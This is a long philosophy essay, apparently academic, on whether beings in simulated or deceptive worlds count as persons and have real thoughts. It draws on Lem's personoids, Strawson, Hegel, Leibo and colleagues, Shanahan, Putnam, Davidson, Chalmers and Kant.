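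In the story, a personoid on its own never gets beyond a rudimentary stage, because it has nobody to talk to and its thinking deteriorates without speech. Groups of four to seven do best at developing speech, exploring their world and starting a culture, and a good computer can hold about a thousand personoids. These numbers are fictional, not evidence, but the story clearly illustrates how natives could make persons of one another. They teach one another to speak, argue about what they owe and expect reasons from anyone who disagrees, so they have both an upbringing and company.

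Some of them wonder whether their world has a creator. One, called Adan, reasons that an all-powerful creator who wanted them to believe in him could have given them proof. Since the creator hasn't, he can't fairly punish them for doubting, and they owe him no service. The Latin title refers to this refusal to serve. Adan adds that someone who does good is good whether or not a god exists. Dobb, who is listening, accepts the argument. He could add an afterlife to the program and reward the believers, but thinks this would be shamelessly selfish. He also expects the university to tire of the electricity bills one day and make him switch the machine off.

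The story creates a problem for the status claim because the personoids treat one another as persons, while the university treats them as an expense. A defender could say that personhood is relative to a community, just as a marriage may be valid in one country and void in another. But then the university would make no mistake about the personoids when it ended their world, and Dobb, who intends to delay that for as long as he can, clearly thinks it would wrong them. If relations make persons at all, the personoids' relations with one another should be enough, whatever the university thinks of them.

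Natives in a patchy world could probably keep such a community going. If streets sometimes vanished, people would miss appointments, and their neighbours would learn to accept this as we accept a cancelled train. A promise to come on Tuesday would be a promise to come if there was still a way to get there. But people must be able to tell who made the promise. If faces changed overnight, they could identify one another by asking what they remembered. In a lawless world neither faces nor answers would stay the same for long enough for people to recognise one another, so no community could form.

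### The captive and her sister

The schoolteacher who went under the cap at forty had a normal upbringing, so only the company and status claims could count against her being a person. Some evidence supports the company claim. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described prisoners in solitary confinement in Massachusetts who hallucinated, panicked and could not concentrate. The prisoners were suing over their conditions, which may have affected what they told him, and a later study in Colorado found much less decline. Still, many people deteriorate when they are alone for long enough.

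But those prisoners knew that they were alone. The captive seems to have a staff room full of colleagues who greet her, contradict her and ask to borrow her pen. Apparent company will probably keep her mind intact as well as real company would, for as long as she believes in it. Someone who insisted that only real company counts would have to say that she stopped being a person, suddenly or slowly, even though her thoughts, feelings and conduct remained just as they would have been in a real school.

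She also has real ties that the operator hasn't cut. If she promised to visit her sister, she still owes her the visit, though she has a good excuse for not going. She can ask herself what her sister would think of the way she treated Tom, and draw on forty years of real conversations to answer. Hegel's argument gives no reason to think that a self needs its recognition constantly renewed. Her sister also still treats her as a person by looking for her.

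### What it is to treat someone as a person

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson described how people who treat one another as persons respond to each other's goodwill or ill will with what he called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude, resentment, hurt feelings and forgiveness. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes me resent him. The alternative is the objective attitude, which means seeing a human being as something to manage, cure or train. He observed that if my attitude to a man is wholly objective, I can fight him but not quarrel with him, and can only pretend to reason with him. He thought people could see an ordinary adult this way for a time, out of policy or curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement, but could not live like that.

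Strawson thought that reactive attitudes could be out of place, as they are towards a very young child, so he didn't hold that treating something as a person makes it one. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who write about robots and animals, come closer to that view, although their subject is moral standing in general. They object to the usual assumption that we should find out what properties a being has before deciding how to treat it, arguing that nobody can check directly whether another being is conscious, and that people don't come to care about dogs or babies by checking. In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh argued that moral standing grows out of the relations in which a being appears to us. Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), adapted Emmanuel Levinas's idea that another's face makes a demand on me before I know what kind of being is looking at me.

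In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) accept the status claim outright. They propose that an entity is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to regard it as having certain rights and responsibilities. This depends on what a society's members punish or tolerate, not on the entity's nature. They therefore treat a person as a bundle of obligations with an address, meaning a name, body or registration through which others can find it and hold it to account.

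Leibo and colleagues think societies can grant some parts of this bundle without the others. Courts can arrest a ship and hear claims against it when its owners are out of reach. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and the law recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori. Nobody had to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues add that a family might feel bound to protect a program modelled on a dead grandmother, whether or not deleting it would cause pain. They mainly discuss AI agents, but a society could also give natives part of the bundle, such as the right to own property without the right to vote. It would need to give each native a stable address, because a program in debt might copy itself and start again under another name. A human debtor can't easily do this, since she would need a new body and new acquaintances.

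Like the legal personhood of companies, these examples don't settle what makes the schoolteacher a person. The river's supporters didn't have to think it could keep a promise, but people who wonder whether a native is a person usually want to know whether the native can do things like that.

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) draws on the later Wittgenstein to take a similar approach to consciousness. He denies that there is a hidden fact about whether a strange being is conscious, beyond its behaviour, its workings and how a community that knows about both comes to speak of it. His real-life example is the octopus. Divers spent years among octopuses, a scientific review found that they met seven of its eight criteria for sentience, and in 2022 British law recognised them as sentient.

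Shanahan also imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists work out that the cube is running a simulated world with an agent in it, and engineers learn to insert and control an object in that world so that people can interact with the agent. These people may or may not come to treat it as a fellow conscious being. Before the engineers arrive, the agent is a native of its world with no known company. Shanahan considers it a candidate for consciousness because somebody could, in principle, meet it. He says the same of a brain in a vat, since someone could reconnect it to its body. The schoolteacher qualifies even more easily, because anyone who found her could pull off the cap.

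This requirement is far weaker than the status claim, because a being can meet it even if nobody knows it exists. Shanahan also thinks agreement has to be informed. He worries that someone might trick a community into believing chatbots are conscious, and says this would not be the kind of consensus he has in mind. The same should hold for the opposite trick. If the operator convinced a town of natives that one of their neighbours was a puppet, they might all stop speaking to her, but their agreement would not settle her status.

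### Alone among puppets

Now suppose the schoolteacher has worn the cap from birth and a program runs everyone she meets. These puppets answered her babbling, corrected her grammar and looked hurt when she hit them, but none of them has ever thought about her.

If an upbringing matters for what it does to a child, puppets could provide one, just as a flight simulator can train a pilot who has never left the ground. Honneth described the confidence that children gain from love, and it seems that a child can gain it from love that she only believes in. On Menkiti's view the puppets cannot help her, because they don't form a community and there is nobody to whom she could owe a duty. He would have to deny that she is a person, even if she reasons and feels exactly as a real teacher does. Gyekye could say that she was born with the capacities of a person and has developed them in very odd circumstances.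 (Davidson's argument that thought itself needs a second person threatens her at an earlier point, before personhood comes up.)

She mistakes puppets for people, which reverses the error of Hegel's master, who sees a person as a tool. Neither receives the recognition that Hegel required, so on a strict reading of his argument she should not be self-conscious. That is hard to believe of someone who can worry that she is late for work and wonder whether she is a good teacher. A follower of Hegel might answer that she receives recognition second-hand, because whoever designed the puppets copied their behaviour from people who did recognise one another. If so, she has learned what a self is from real selves, much as a reader can learn about friendship from a novel. But if second-hand recognition is enough, nobody has to recognise her in particular for her to be self-conscious.

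Many of her reactive attitudes respond to intentions that nobody had. She resents a colleague's insult, though no colleague meant her any harm, and she is grateful for help that nobody chose to give. But when she feels guilty for snapping at Tom, she is judging her own ill will, which was real. She takes part in human relationships rather as a violinist might play a duet with a recording, listening and adjusting, and she can play her own part well or badly.

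The status claim makes the schoolteacher's standing depend on people outside whom she has never met. If she has a human body, a society's rules about human beings might cover her even if nobody knew where she was, as they cover a castaway on an uncharted island. If she were a simulated native without a human body, there might be no such rule. On the view that Leibo and colleagues defend, she then wouldn't be a person until somebody made a rule that covered her, even though she could have exactly the same thoughts as the schoolteacher with a human body.

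### When the deceiver is her only company

The lone schoolteacher has some company if the operator himself speaks through every puppet. When she apologises to Tom, the operator hears and understands her. It is less clear whether he thereby recognises her as a person.

Like the forger in Dennett's example, the operator depends on his victim's reasoning, so in one respect he already treats the schoolteacher as a reasoner. Frederick Douglass argued similarly in an 1852 speech that the slaveholding states had laws against teaching slaves to read and write, and that nobody passes such laws about cattle. By passing these laws, the slaveholders admitted that the slaves were human beings with minds. The operator similarly admits that the schoolteacher has a mind each time he gets the handwriting right in an essay she is about to mark.

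An angler also studies what a trout will take for a fly, but he relies only on the trout's appetite. The operator gives the schoolteacher reasons and counts on her to weigh them, yet he offers them only because of what they will make her do. Kant thought this was what made a false promise wrong. The victim cannot possibly agree to the way the promiser is using her, because the trick works only while she doesn't know about it. Strawson's remark about pretending to reason fits the operator almost literally. When she argues with a colleague about homework, the operator may let her win because he wants her in a good mood on Friday, regardless of how strong her argument is.

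A deceiver can still recognize the person he deceives. A poker player who bluffs tries to mislead his opponent, but she knows the rules, agreed to play and may bluff him in return. If he cheats, she can demand her money back. The schoolteacher never agreed to anything and doesn't know there is anyone she could demand an explanation from. The operator knows that she is a reasoner and constantly acts on that knowledge, but he doesn't accept that he has to answer to her. Hegel's master, who relied on his slave to understand orders, was in the same position. The operator's conduct is good evidence that she has the abilities of a person, but it isn't recognition.

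That could change even if he never revealed himself. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes love letters in another man's name, and Roxane falls in love with the mind behind them. She is wrong about who is writing, but Cyrano means what he writes and her answers move him. The operator might likewise invent a pupil to keep the schoolteacher busy and find, after some years, that he cares what she thinks. Suppose she tells the pupil that it is cruel to keep someone waiting for news, and the operator sees that she is right and stops doing it to her. He has changed his conduct because of her reasons, so he has begun to treat her as someone he answers to. This recognition is still badly incomplete, because she can't resent the deception or forgive him for it while he keeps her from knowing about it or him.

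### A person whom everyone ignores

The most obvious objection to all these views is that a person does not stop being one when everyone ignores her. If everyone in a city decided to act as if one woman weren't there, with shopkeepers looking through her and neighbours never answering her, they would be treating a person abominably. If this treatment made her less than a person, it would become less wrong the longer it went on.

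This case doesn't refute the upbringing claim, since the woman grew up long ago. The native assembled this morning is a harder case for the claim, because it never had a childhood. If it can make a promise and be ashamed of breaking it, a missing childhood seems a poor reason to deny that it is a person. A defender could reply that upbringing is how human beings acquire the abilities of persons, and that other beings might acquire them differently. That makes the claim very plausible, but it is then about how persons develop rather than what a person is.

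Defenders of the claim that a person needs company can say that isolation destroys personhood slowly. After a week the woman is a person in distress, and after twenty years she might have little ability left to think and plan. That may be true, but a view that bases personhood on consciousness and rationality would explain the loss equally well. If her mind were still intact after twenty years, as some prisoners' minds are, hardly anyone would say that lack of company had made her stop being a person.

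The objection is most damaging to the status claim. One reply is to accept the consequence, at least in law. Leibo and colleagues recall the medieval practice of outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from someone and private individuals could then legally punish him. An outlaw did lose much of his legal personhood. But he was a man both before and after the court outlawed him, and it did so because he had failed to answer for his actions, which courts don't expect wild animals to do.

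A more promising reply is that a society's norms confer the status, so a few people's behaviour can't remove it. Leibo and colleagues stress that individuals are largely powerless to change an established norm alone. The neighbours are breaking a rule that still protects the woman. The same reply applies to the captive. In England, if nobody has known a missing woman to be alive for seven years, a court can declare her dead. If she then returns, the court can revoke the declaration, and everyone will agree that it was mistaken and she was alive all along.

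This doesn't help when the norm itself is at fault, as it was for the people in Young's example whom the Nazi regime regarded as non-persons. Leibo and colleagues answer that someone who calls a being a person is insisting that the obligations in the bundle should come before other considerations, not reporting a fact about its nature. On this reading, an abolitionist in a slave society was demanding a new norm. Abolitionists did demand one, but Douglass declined to argue that slaves were human beings because slaveholders had already conceded it in their own laws, and they could concede it only if it was already true.

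The remaining option is that persons are the beings others ought to recognise, whether or not anyone does. Honneth moved towards this view in later work, describing recognition as a response to valuable qualities that people already have. The view gives the right answer about the ignored woman, the slaves and the schoolteacher among her puppets. But it gives up the status claim, because something about these people must make recognition the right response. Most likely, it is that they have experiences, can reason and can answer for what they do. Relations would still determine much of what people owe one another, and perhaps how they come to have those qualities.

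Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could object that nobody can describe a person outside all relations, because whoever describes the ignored woman and feels sorry for her is already related to her. The storyteller is related to her, but the city was ignoring her before anyone told the story. The operator could also die and leave his program running, with nobody else knowing that someone was under the cap. If being a person consisted in actually being treated as one, the lone schoolteacher would stop being a person at that moment, halfway through a lesson.

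## Whether a deceived being has thoughts about anything

When the schoolteacher wonders whether Tom has finished his essay, she seems to be thinking about a boy and an essay. If she has worn the cap from birth, she has never encountered a boy or an essay. Some theories of meaning imply that her thought is about something else, such as the program that produces what she sees and hears. Others imply that it isn't about anything, so she only seems to be thinking.

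If she has no real thoughts, most accounts of personhood exclude her, because they require abilities that depend on thought. She can't check her beliefs against each other if they have no content, intend to apologise without some idea of what an apology is, or recognise anyone as a person without thinking of them as one. She might still have experiences, since she can feel pain without being able to think about what hurts, and that would make her a moral patient. But even Locke's version of the consciousness view would exclude her, because she couldn't think of herself as herself.

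### Putnam on water and vats

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. Putnam thought that when a speaker on Earth in 1750 says "water", she means the stuff that she drinks and washes in, which is H2O, while her double on Twin Earth means XYZ. As Verheggen (2017) explains in *Davidson’s Semantic Externalism*, neither speaker would have known that they were talking about different liquids.

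This is the standard example of content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. If it is right, two people can have the same experiences but different thoughts, so the operator may give the schoolteacher exactly the experiences of a real teacher without giving her the same thoughts.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described a world in which every sentient being is, and always has been, a brain in a vat attached to a machine. None has ever had contact with a tree. Putnam compared their words and mental pictures to the track of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him. Similarly, a brain that thinks "There is a tree in front of me" isn't thinking about trees, however vivid the picture in its mind.

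He used this against sceptics who claim that we might be such brains ourselves:

1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "brain" refers either to nothing or to something inside the machine's false world, such as the image of a brain.
2. I am not an image of a brain, so in that case "I am a brain in a vat" isn't true when I say it.
3. If I am not a brain in a vat, the sentence isn't true either.
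4. So it is never true when I say it.

The argument does not help a captive. The schoolteacher who went under the cap at forty had already learned the words "cap" and "brain" from people who used them for caps and brains, so if she suspects that someone has put a cap on her, she is right. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, names eight philosophers who have made this objection to externalist replies to scepticism. But the captive's thoughts, true or false, are still about the things she takes them to be about.

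Putnam left open what a native's words refer to. In a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Putnam suggested three things that "tree" could refer to: a tree in the image, the signals that make a brain seem to see one, or whatever part of the program sends those signals. On any of these theories, a native that thinks there is a tree in front of it is right.

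Chalmers likes this conclusion but doubts that externalism supports it. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" in response to real chemical changes, but it referred to nothing, because what causes people to use a word need not be what the word refers to. A native's "tree" could likewise refer to nothing. He also thinks cases like Twin Earth work only for some words. We can easily imagine "water" referring to another liquid elsewhere, but it is hard to see how "three", "see", "cause" or "person" could refer to anything else when a competent speaker uses them. So if a native surrounded by puppets thinks she is talking to three philosophers, reinterpreting her words won't make her right.

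If this objection is right, more of a native's beliefs are false, but we also have more reason to think she has beliefs. If "three" and "person" mean the same to her as they do to us, a deceiver can't remove the content of those thoughts by choosing her surroundings.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson arrived at a similar view by asking how people understand one another. He imagined an interpreter who has to learn a foreign language with no dictionary and no bilingual helper. His argument, which Verheggen reconstructs in detail, can be extended to natives as follows:

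1. There is nothing more to what a speaker means than a well-placed interpreter could find out.
2. At first, the interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true and what is happening around them at the time.
3. She can turn these observations into a translation only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about their surroundings. Davidson called this the principle of charity.
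4. So, in the simplest cases, a speaker's beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them.
5. A program regularly causes a native's beliefs about its surroundings, so those beliefs are about parts of the program, and most of them are true.

If the speaker says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the interpreter may guess that it means "There goes a rabbit". She has to hear it on many more occasions, and compare it with many other words, before she can rule out "There goes something furry".

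Davidson didn't discuss brains in vats directly, but Richard Rorty extended the argument to them in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Rorty argued that when such a brain seems to report that it is eating tofu, we have to translate its words as a report that it is connected to a certain sector of the computer's hard drive. This translation is too crude even by Davidson's standards. As Verheggen explains, an interpreter has to capture both which thing a speaker is thinking of and how she thinks of it. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, yet someone can be surprised to learn that they are the same. The tofu eater would be at least as surprised to learn about the hard drive. To explain why she is chewing, an interpreter has to say that she thinks of the tofu as food.

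If Davidson is right, an operator who tries to deceive a native about nearly everything will fail, because he keeps supplying the regular causes that give the native's words their meaning. He can still deceive it about particular matters, for instance by having a puppet lie about where it left the chalk.

The schoolteacher who has worn the cap since birth is a less clear case than Putnam's brains. Her operator speaks English and taught her the word "desk" through his puppets. People who have never seen a tiger can still talk about tigers, because they learned the word from others who had. If she learned "desk" from the operator in this way, her word may refer to real desks, in which case she is wrong whenever she thinks she is sitting at one. This can't happen in Putnam's story, because nobody in it has ever been outside a vat.

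### A replica with no past

Davidson's theory makes thought depend on a history of dealings with the world. In 1987 he imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman talks and behaves just as Davidson would, but it didn't learn its words from anything, so Davidson denied that it means anything by them or has any thoughts. The native assembled this morning with forty years of invented memories seems to be in the same position.

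Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, finds Davidson's argument unconvincing. Swampman can't remember Davidson's house because it has never been there, but it could still know what "house" means, just as someone who has forgotten where he lives can sincerely ask where his house is. Davidson also relied on the fact that Swampman never learned the word. If learning a word requires consciously grasping its meaning, ordinary people haven't learned most of their words either. If it requires only some causal process that leaves a speaker able to use the word, the lightning that created Swampman was such a process. Without these two points, Ludwig thinks, our intuitions give us no reason to believe either that Swampman has thoughts or that it lacks them.

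He then asks the reader to imagine being the replica. If you had come into existence a moment ago with all your present memories, you would have no parents or friends, and you would be wrong about almost everything you think you have done. Your thought about the man you met last Friday would be about nobody. But the supposition doesn't seem incoherent, and you could work out which thoughts you would still have if it were true. Ludwig concludes that a being with no history could have thoughts. He calls the thoughts you would still have "Cartesian thoughts" and considers them the most important when we deliberate about what to do.

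Anyone who can carry out this exercise is already thinking, so it can't show us what it would be like for the replica if the replica had no thoughts. It does show that we can't find a guarantee of our own past by inspecting our thoughts. Ludwig doesn't claim much more than this. He says that whether a physical duplicate would in fact have thoughts is an empirical question that philosophy can't answer.

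Even if Davidson is right, a native with no past could come to have thoughts. It would begin acquiring the right kind of history as soon as it started dealing with things and talking to its neighbours, though it is unclear when it would have enough. Davidson would have to deny that it made a promise if it said "I'll help you tomorrow" in its first minute, but he could accept that it did if it said this a year later.

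### Why Robinson might need Friday

Davidson also thought that interacting with objects is not enough to give a being thoughts. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy 2003) discusses his claim that a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone all his life would have no thoughts. Suppose this Robinson says "banana" whenever he sees one. The fruit, the light it reflects and the stimulation of his eyes all help cause him to say the word. Davidson held that nothing about Robinson alone can determine which of these causes he is talking about. He wrote that "the solipsist's world can be any size" and concluded that it isn't a world.

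Suppose that Friday arrives and also reacts to bananas, and that each man notices the other's reactions. If we trace the causes of both men's reactions to bananas, the two lines meet at the fruit, because the stimulation of Robinson's eyes doesn't cause Friday's reactions to bananas. Davidson called this triangulation. He thought that two lionesses hunting a gazelle triangulate in a primitive way, by watching the gazelle and each other, but that only creatures who talk to each other can have thoughts.

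His other reason for requiring company was that believing something requires understanding that the belief could be false, which one can learn only by finding that someone else's responses differ from one's own.

Montminy replies that Robinson could learn about error by himself. A stick looks bent in water and straight from another angle, so at least one of these impressions must be wrong. Every stone Robinson has thrown into the pond has sunk, but today the pond is frozen and the stone bounces. A horse in the distance seems to have three legs, and he can imagine that it would seem to have four if he were closer.

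Montminy also compares two occasions on which Robinson says "banana" in the same circumstances, one just before he first meets Friday and one afterwards. Davidson didn't claim that the meeting teaches Robinson a new way of looking at bananas, so it is hard to see why the word should be about the fruit only on the second occasion. Montminy argues that thought requires at most the ability to triangulate, whether or not the thinker has ever done so.

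Montminy doesn't think that Friday's arrival would remove the ambiguity anyway. An interpreter could take both men to be talking about stimulations that come from bananas, and could reinterpret "ripe" and all their other words so that every sentence would be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. The same ambiguity affects everyone's words, but he sees no reason to conclude from it that nobody thinks.

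Verheggen defends Davidson but gives up part of his argument by agreeing that we can describe a solitary creature as reacting to things at a distance from it. For her, the serious difficulty is which aspect of those things its words are about. When Robinson says "banana", he might mean the fruit, its colour or its curved shape. Any two objects are alike in countless ways, so for him to mean something definite, some likenesses must count and others must not, and he must be able to get this wrong. While he is alone, she argues, he can decide what counts as the same only from his own point of view. Two speakers can disagree and then settle the matter in a way that isn't simply up to either of them. Once they have agreed on what a word means, whether it applies to the thing in front of them no longer depends on what they say.

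The two speakers must already have a language to negotiate about meanings in this way, so the account can't explain how anyone acquires a first language. Verheggen accepts this and claims only to have found a necessary condition for meaning.

Verheggen's argument is stronger in the case of the frozen pond than in that of the bent stick. Robinson has to decide for himself whether a frozen pond still counts as a pond, and nobody can tell him he has chosen badly. But he can't decide that the stick is both bent and straight, so his impressions conflict whatever he prefers. Two people also seem able to settle on an arbitrary answer, much as one person can. Verheggen may be right that people learn what a mistake is by arguing with one another, but it is harder to believe that an islander who avoids rotten fruit, and is annoyed with himself when he misjudges it, has never had a thought.

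The schoolteacher among puppets has had more practice at conversation than Robinson. She has lost an argument with colleagues about whether a piece of chalk is blue or green. If the operator spoke through the puppets, he was a second person reacting to the same image of chalk, which she saw under the cap and he saw on a screen. If a program spoke for them, she has never triangulated with anybody. Davidson's view then implies that she has no thoughts, even if every conversation in her life has been word for word what it would have been with the operator. She can still have thoughts on Montminy's weaker requirement, because anyone who took off the cap and talked to her could soon triangulate with her.

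### Whether the false world is real

Philosophers who think that a native has mostly true beliefs usually argue from a theory of what its words refer to, but Chalmers argues from a theory of what physical things are. He thinks that to be a photon is to travel, carry energy and interact with matter in the ways physics describes. Physicists don't claim to know what, if anything, underlies this behaviour. It might be computation, in which case photons would be made of bits and would still be real.

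He needs a premise he calls structuralism, that most of our claims about the external world are about structure. In a good simulation, something holds up books, blocks anyone who walks into it and stays where it is overnight, as a desk does. On this view it is a desk, made of data as other desks are made of atoms. Helton explains that an externalist like Putnam says a native's sentence "I am on a train" is true in the native's language, in which "train" means something unfamiliar to us, while a structuralist can say that the sentence is true in our language.

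In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep human beings in a simulated city. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, writes that if the machines believe they are deceiving people about whether there are tables, "they are making a philosophical mistake". They may succeed in deceiving people about what the tables are made of, and they could spread lies about particular matters, as people do in the ordinary world. Chalmers doubts that anyone could create a world in which every belief was an illusion, but he treats interference with a victim's reasoning as a separate problem that has little to do with simulation.

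Chalmers's view does require a working model of the world. If the operator stores a classroom in a computer and updates it as the schoolteacher moves about, something in the computer serves as the desk behind her while she faces the board. If he only plays a film in the cap and makes sure she never turns round at the wrong moment, there is nothing behind her. Chalmers says that living in a scripted film like this isn't living in a simulation.

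Terry Horgan objects that structure isn't enough. As Chalmers reports in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Horgan holds that experience directly acquaints us with certain properties, especially spatial ones, and that we then attribute them to the things around us. When a native sees a square desk, it takes something nearby to be square. But the data behind the desk might be spread across a dozen chips in no particular shape, so on Horgan's view the native is wrong.

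Chalmers replies that if this is an error, we all make it. We see an apple as if a simple, glowing redness covered its skin, but physicists find only a surface that reflects some wavelengths more than others. He calls the properties things seem to have in experience "Edenic", after an imagined Eden where things were just as they looked. Apples aren't red in the Edenic sense, but people are still right to call them red. Horgan accepts something similar for colour but not for space. Chalmers answers that relativity has already shown that space isn't as we experience it, just as optics showed this for colour. We experience space as a fixed container, the same for everyone, whereas physicists describe it as curved and relative to an observer's motion, yet people are still right to say that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall.

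One weakness of the comparison is that relativity corrects our idea of space only imperceptibly at the scale of a classroom, while the chips may have no arrangement that resembles a classroom at all. Someone could accept the small correction and still deny that the scattered data is a square desk. Chalmers has to answer that resemblance doesn't matter, and that anything counts as space if things move through it continuously, affect nearby things more than distant ones, and look as far away as they are.

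Christopher Peacocke tests this answer with a flat world of sounds, where each sound interacts only with others close to it in pitch. Pitch then behaves in some ways like a third dimension of space, but Peacocke thinks it obviously isn't one. Chalmers asks us to suppose that scientists discovered that one of the three dimensions of our own world had been pitch all along. He thinks we would say they had found out what that dimension consists of, not that the world was flat. This is plausible, but partly because pitch in his version also produces our experiences of depth or height. In *Skepticism revisited*, Hanley (2016) argues from the meaning of words for natural kinds that Chalmers's view doesn't defeat the sceptic, even if it is otherwise attractive.

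This dispute matters less for personhood than Davidson's does. If Horgan is right, the native's beliefs about the shapes and positions of things get their content from its experience, so it has those beliefs even though a great many of them are false. The same is true of the victims in the new evil demon problem, who reason well from misleading appearances.

Structuralism also gives a lone subject fewer true beliefs than it gives other natives. Helton argues that something may be a molecule or a train just by playing an observable part, but that being in pain or afraid of dying takes more than that. If the puppets have no minds, the schoolteacher is right that there are thirty desks in her classroom but wrong that Tom is disappointed. Her errors would also extend to politics, religion and art, because, as Helton points out, much of what we know about these subjects concerns what people think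 and want.

The table applies the views of Putnam, Davidson and the structuralists to three cases in an orderly world. The captive went under the cap at forty, the native grew up among other natives, and the lone subject has only ever met puppets controlled by a program.

| | Putnam | Davidson | Structuralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | Her old words still refer to real things, so many of her new beliefs are false. | She has thoughts because she spent forty years among real things and people. Many of the new ones are false. | She has thoughts. The things around her are real digital objects, but she is wrong about what and where they are. |
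| Native | If its words refer to anything, they refer to parts of its own world, and its beliefs are mostly true. | It has thoughts about whatever regularly causes them, and they are mostly true. | It has mostly true beliefs about real things made of computation. |
| Lone subject | The same as for the native, because the argument doesn't require company. | She has no thoughts. | She is mostly right about objects but wrong about other minds. |

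### When nothing regularly causes a word

All these views rely on some regularity. Suppose a native says "cup" a hundred times. The same record in the program causes ninety-seven of these uses, and in the other three a fault makes a different record look like the first. On Davidson's view, the word refers to the cup in the first record, and the native made three mistakes. But if a hundred unrelated events caused the hundred uses, even an interpreter who could inspect the whole computer would have no reason to choose any one of them as what the word refers to.

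She could say that "cup" means "event 1 or event 2 or event 3", and so on through the list. Then the native would have been right every time, however it used the word. Montminy notes similarly that if "banana" meant any stimulation that makes Robinson say "banana", Robinson could never be wrong. A word that its user can't misapply has no definite meaning, so the long list doesn't give "cup" a definite meaning.

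In a patchy world, this problem usually affects only some thoughts. If the program keeps one record of a cup in the kitchen and another of the same cup in the garden, an inhabitant's phrase "my cup" may not refer definitely to either. Her thought that it is chipped could be true of both records, but her thought that it is in the kitchen fits only one. She can still think about cups in general, because most cups in her world have one record each. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* discusses the view of the philosopher Philip Zhai, who required only "a certain degree of coherence and stability" to count a virtual world as equal to the physical one. A world where a street occasionally disappears could meet that standard.

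A lawless world leaves much less room for thoughts about anything. Nothing there regularly causes an inhabitant to use any word, so on Davidson's view its words have no meaning. A second speaker wouldn't help, because the two can't agree on which similarities matter when none of them recurs. On structuralism, there are no ordinary objects to think about either, since nothing there holds up books or stays in place long enough to be a desk. Robinson's ways of learning about error would mostly fail too, because they depend on things lasting long enough to be checked, as when someone looks again at a stick that seemed bent.

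A captive in the same world has an advantage over a native because she learned "cup" from cups before her capture. When a cup turns into a loud noise and then a sensation of cold, she can think that this is not how cups behave, and conclude that something has gone badly wrong. On Davidson's view, a native that had never known anything else couldn't have that thought, even though it would be living through the same events. If Kant's argument works, the native wouldn't even have a unified experience of those events. A native that came into existence fully formed might still have Ludwig's Cartesian thoughts and the concepts of three or of a cause, but it is hard to see how a native could acquire those concepts by growing up there.

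### What would settle the dispute

No behavioural test can decide whether Swampman thinks, because it would pass every test that Davidson passed. Examining its brain wouldn't help either, since it is like Davidson's. Ludwig calls the question empirical, but it is hard to say what experiment could settle it.

Progress is more likely to come from a theory of what gives thoughts their content that works in both ordinary cases and these strange ones. Ludwig complained in 1996 that nobody had explained in any detail how relations to the outside world determine what a thought is about. A good theory would have to explain mistakes, such as a frog taking a pellet for a fly or a child calling a fox a dog. If the best explanation of such mistakes relied on the creature's history, Davidson's verdict on Swampman would become more credible, but if it relied only on what the creature can do now, that verdict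 would lose its main support.

The disagreement about Robinson is about whether a thinker can understand error without ever having talked to anyone. The fact that some animals check doubtful judgements before acting on them is relevant, but it can't settle the question while philosophers disagree about whether checking a judgement requires the idea that it might be false. To answer Montminy, Davidson's defenders also need to explain what changes in Robinson when he first meets Friday, besides the fact that they have met.

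Physics could affect the dispute between Chalmers and Horgan. Some physicists suspect that space arises from something more basic that isn't spatial. If they are right, Horgan must say either that nobody has ever sat at a square desk or that a desk can be square even if space isn't what it seems. If he says the second, he will need another reason to deny that the native's desk is square.

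## How much order a mind needs

If nothing regularly causes a native to use a word, the word has no definite meaning for it. Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) makes a stronger claim, that a being whose experience followed no rules couldn't be aware of itself as one subject and wouldn't really have experience at all. If Kant was right, nobody in a lawless world is a person on any account that requires self-consciousness. A deceiver could then end someone's personhood just by scrambling what she saw and heard, without impairing her reasoning.

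### From cinnabar to the self

Kant began with our power to associate one thing with another. Someone who has often handled cinnabar, a heavy red ore of mercury, will think of its weight when they see its colour. Kant imagined a world where cinnabar was sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes heavy and sometimes light. In that world a human being changed sometimes into a fox and sometimes into a bear, and midsummer's day brought fruit in some years and snow in others. The colour of cinnabar would then never bring its weight to mind. We would still have the power of association, but we would never use it or find out that we had it.

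This power mattered to Kant because thinking takes time. Someone drawing a line in her mind has to remember the first part while she adds the next. If she counts but forgets that she has been adding units one by one, she never arrives at a number. She must also recognise that what she is thinking of now is the same as what she was thinking of a moment ago. Her own states change all the time, so Kant didn't believe she could find a lasting self by watching them. She is aware of herself as one subject only because she can connect those states with one another.

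His argument is notoriously hard to follow, but its main steps seem to be these:

1. A subject experiences something, and doesn't merely undergo separate sensations, only if she connects what appears to her now with what appeared before.
2. She can connect appearances only if they are fit for it, which requires some kinds of appearance to go regularly with others. Kant called this fitness "affinity".
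3. She can be aware of herself as one subject only by connecting her appearances according to rules.
4. So without affinity she might have many scattered moments of consciousness, but she couldn't recognise them all as hers.
5. An appearance that could never belong to a single self-conscious subject would be nothing to her.
6. So everything she experiences must have affinity.
7. This is no accident, because her own mind supplies the order that self-consciousness requires.

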